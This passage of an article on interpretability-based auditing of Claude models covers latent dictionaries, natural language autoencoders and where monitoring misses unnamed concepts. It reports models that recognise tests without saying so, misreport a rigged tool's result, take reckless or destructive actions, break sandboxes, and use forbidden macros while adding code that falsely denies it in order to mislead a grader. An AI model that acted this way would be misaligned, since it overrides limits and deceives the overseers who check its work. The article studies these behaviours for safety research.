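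The ranking also includes latents that the researchers did not steer. The label "Word fragments and partial tokens" ranks third on one set of scenarios and fifth on another. The latent that rose most on the financial-crime scenarios is labelled "Sexual/NSFW roleplay", which has no obvious connection to financial crime. It might respond to staged scenes in general, which would fit the other findings, but the published experiments don't settle this.

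Anthropic found no latents about deception or secrecy among those that changed, but warned that these experiments were "far from airtight". One weakness is that the dictionary came from a single snapshot. The researchers checked that its average reconstruction error stayed stable on the other snapshots, but a rare concept that formed later would hardly change that average.

Another method in the same audit needs no dictionary. *Logit diff amplification* exaggerates the difference between two snapshots by sampling each token $t$ with a probability proportional to

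$$p_{\text{new}}(t)\left(\frac{p_{\text{new}}(t)}{p_{\text{old}}(t)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

If training raised a word's probability from 1% to 4%, then $\alpha = 1$ raises it to about 16%, before rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. The amplified model described scenarios as tests more often and earlier in its answers, and it was blunter with users who got facts wrong. This method can expose a change that nobody has named if the change affects the text and a reader notices it.

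### Reading Claude Opus 4.6 in sentences

Anthropic tried three interpretability tools on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026: SAE latents, attribution graphs (which estimate how much each latent contributed to a particular output) and *activation oracles*, which are models trained to answer a researcher's question about an activation. The auditors also used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe an activation in words without needing a specific question.

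A modified copy of Opus 4.6, initially trained on guesses by the older Opus 4.5, generated the descriptions for Opus 4.6.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA over one such conversation and found descriptions of a user whose real first language was Russian, well before any Russian appeared in the answer. This led them to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. They doubt they could have thought of the right question to ask an activation oracle.

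In another case, the model had to use a code tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's text suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand, and an attribution graph confirmed this. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model misreported the tool's result, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

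Both investigations began with behaviour that already looked odd. Describing every activation is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, so auditors have to choose which parts to examine.

They also used the NLA to measure how often the model recognised a test without writing so. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each answer, and a language model checked whether any of them referred to an evaluation. On 10 of 16 test sets, more than 5% of answers had such a description, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its text. Among ordinary coding sessions, 2 of 50 had one, and both were about designing evaluations. On a blackmail scenario, the measure showed less awareness than the model openly expressed, apparently because the 50 tokens rarely included the relevant sentence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to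 compare conditions.

### Monitoring the newest models

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes what Anthropic calls large-scale monitoring of activations on transcripts from reinforcement learning. *Section 4b* of an outside summary of the card describes an automated pipeline that regularly checked samples of the transcripts, using latents for concepts such as reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores answers), deception, evaluation awareness and distress.

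According to *White-Box Interpretability*, another page of the summary, the dictionary again came from a post-training snapshot of the model itself. To find the latents that mattered for a given output, the researchers used gradient attribution. In its usual form, this multiplies a latent's strength by the slope of the output with respect to it:

$$\text{attribution}_j = z_j\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_j},$$

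where $m$ is, for example, the log-probability of the action the model took. A latent with strength 4 and slope 0.5 gets a score of 2. The score doesn't depend on the label, but someone has to choose $m$.

In June 2026 tests, Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware, as it acted, that these actions were transgressive. Its written reasoning was also denser, harder to read and more laden with jargon than its predecessors'.

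Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two models, released that November, are one underlying model with different safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, and it compensates partly with interpretability, along with outside tests and monitoring during training. Gaps in the interpretability tools matter more as behavioural tests become less informative.

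Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses the results of its alignment tests to argue that severe, pervasive misalignment in a model is unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. During such a change, new concepts would also be most likely to appear faster than auditors could update their tools.

### Which steps need a concept in advance

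Auditors can miss an unnamed concept at several points, although some steps don't need a name at all.

| Step | What someone has to supply first |
|---|---|
| Ranking latents by change | Prompts, which here mostly tested for known kinds of misbehaviour |
| Choosing latents by label | A sense of which labels matter |
| Subtracting activations on paired prompts | A description of both sides of the contrast |
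| Monitoring selected latents | A list of concepts |
| Asking an activation oracle | A question |
| Searching NLA descriptions | The concept to search for |
| Gradient attribution | An output to explain |
| Logit diff amplification | An earlier model for comparison |

Probes are the clearest case because they need examples that somebody has already sorted. Searching labels has a similar limit. A search for "evaluation" among the Sonnet 4.5 latents would have matched none of the four labels the researchers singled out. A search for "test" would have matched one of the six further latents, labelled "Lessons or tests from fate or God".

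In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared a linear probe on a model's activations with classifiers that used a few SAE latents. Both had to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests in styles that the training examples didn't cover. The probe handled the new styles almost perfectly, while the SAE classifiers did clearly worse. Training SAEs specifically on chat text closed only about half the gap. A probe also did worse on SAE reconstructions than on the real activations, so the SAEs were discarding information that the task needed. The team then made SAE research a lower priority.

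This is good evidence that an auditor who already has examples of a concept should train a probe. But the comparison's design favours known concepts. Training uses the labels to find the best direction for the probe but doesn't use them for the SAE, and the test doesn't measure whether the SAE finds concepts that nobody had labelled. The position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* concludes that SAEs are better suited to exploring than to acting on known concepts.

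Later results are mixed on both uses. Naihin and Stambler's new encoder narrowed the gap for known concepts by making single latents better classifiers. The Sonnet 4.5 audit supports the exploratory use, since its ranking turned up latents that nobody had asked for. But among runs of the early snapshot in which the model didn't mention a test, the activity of those latents only weakly separated the runs that ended in misbehaviour from those that didn't.

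The exploratory use did worse in an experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues on the model that secretly exploited biases in reward models. They gave an auditing agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, different sets of tools and counted how often it found the cause of the model's behaviour. Adding an SAE did not reliably help, whichever other tools the agent had, but adding an NLA let the agent succeed even without access to the training data.

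In earlier work, agents succeeded with an SAE whose training text included the fabricated documents about the biases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that such an SAE is just a complicated way of searching that text. Agents that could search the pretraining text directly often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. This works only if the agent can guess the right words.

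### A vague label in a hypothetical audit

Suppose auditors have a new dictionary of a million latents for their model. They run an early snapshot and the final model on 100 test prompts of 2,000 tokens each, and rank the latents by how much their average strength per token rose from the snapshot to the final model. A latent that is active at strength 5 on 10% of tokens has an average of 0.5.

| Label | Early snapshot | Final model | Rise | Rank |
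|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional scenarios | 5 on 10% of tokens | 5 on 20% | 0.50 | 1 |
| Short words in instructions | 8 on 1% | 8 on 5% | 0.32 | 4 |
| Requests for privacy | 6 on 2% | 6 on 4% | 0.12 | 31 |
| Rare technical terms | Never active | 40 on 0.05% | 0.02 | 2,600 |

The auditors have time to consider the top 50. A language model reads the 50 labels and keeps nine that might be relevant to safety, including the ones about fiction and privacy. It drops "short words in instructions", although that latent rose the fourth most. The auditors steer with the nine, find nothing alarming, and report that no latent related to deception increased.

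Suppose the dropped latent tracks a distinction between two kinds of instruction, and English has no short phrase for that distinction. The label sounds trivial because the latent is active on words such as "all" and "each". The final model falsely reports that it has finished a job in 12 of 100 runs, and in 3 of 100 when this latent is set to zero.

The auditors could have found this by steering with all 50 latents and counting false reports, which takes 5,000 runs. If a latent had no effect, a difference as large as 12 false reports against 3 would occur about 1.6% of the time, so 50 latents with no effect would produce about one false alarm. Repeating the test on 400 new prompts for each latent that showed such a difference would remove most false alarms. If the auditors already had a transcript containing a false report, gradient attribution would take even less compute, because it can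 rank the relevant latent highly regardless of its label.

Both remedies work only if people can recognise the outcome, which is a weaker requirement than having a name for the concept. This resembles Christiano's suggestion that events people can't understand are mainly dangerous if they have consequences people can understand. But the auditors still have to think of counting false reports.

The latent for rare technical terms is a different problem because it never reaches the list. It activates very strongly but rarely, so its average over 200,000 tokens is close to zero. Ranking latents by their highest activation on any token would move it up, but also many latents that had one odd spike.

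### Would better tools close the gap?

Auditors can retrain their dictionaries, and the Claude audits suggest that they do. The dictionaries and NLAs in those audits came from the model under audit or a snapshot of it, so the audits avoided the simplest version of the problem, which is reading a new model through an old model's vocabulary.

The choice of text is a more likely source of gaps. About 95% of the text used to train the Claude NLAs resembled pretraining text, and the rest came from conversations with earlier Claude models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe this as standard practice. If a new model uses a concept mainly in its own long tasks, the concept will seldom appear in such text, and even a retrained dictionary may leave it out. Auditors could reduce this risk by collecting activations while the new model works on such tasks.

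Stronger models can also describe their own activations. The best evidence for this is the reward-model experiment, where the verbalizer could draw on what the model under audit had learned in training, which an older model could not have done.

A deceptive model might not describe itself honestly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the verbalizer might, because its reward depends on putting the activation's content into the text, but they warn that it might also infer things the activation doesn't contain. For a concept without a word, a stronger labeller can at best write a longer and more exact description. To see how much this helps, auditors could have an older and a newer model label the same latents, then test how well each set of labels predicts the latents' activity on closely related passages. If only the newer model's labels work for a latent, the problem was the labeller.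 Latents that neither model can label well would be candidates for the kind of teaching that Schut and colleagues tried with grandmasters.

The most serious objection is that dangerous behaviour may depend entirely on familiar concepts. The findings so far do involve such concepts, including staged scenes, a rigged tool and actions the model recognised as transgressive. In one training run, Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros (small automated scripts), but it used one anyway and added a line of code stating that it had not. The NLA's text described that line as a way to mislead a grader.

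These examples partly reflect the method, because auditors publish what they can recognise. But the objection still has some force, since all of these behaviours are bad for reasons that people understand. The reward-model biases, for example, are direct evidence that a missing entry can make a dictionary less useful in an audit, but there is no direct evidence yet that a concept people have no word for has hidden a danger.

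Developers could collect such evidence with fairly little effort. Anthropic published its ten highest-ranked latents for each set of prompts, including those with vague labels. If system cards also included each label's score on new text and the effect of steering with each latent, readers could see how many of the latents with unhelpful labels change what the model does.
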